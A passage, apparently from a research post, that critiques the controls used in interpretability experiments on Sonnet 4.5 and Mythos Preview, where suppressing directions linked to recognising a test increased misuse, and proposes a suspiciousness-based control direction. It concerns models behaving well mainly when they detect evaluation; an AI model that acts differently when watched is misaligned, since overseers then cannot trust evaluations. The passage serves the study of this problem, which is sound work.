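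By this standard, the random features in the Sonnet 4.5 study are a weak control, much like the random direction with matching geometry. The pairs of unrelated sentences used for Mythos Preview are a better one. Neither control rules out the possibility that the suppressed directions also help the model recognise wrongdoing. To test this, researchers could build a direction from pairs of prompts that differ in how suspicious the request is, with no hint of a test in either prompt. If suppressing that direction increased misuse just as much, the original increase would be poor evidence that the model had behaved well because it recognised a test.
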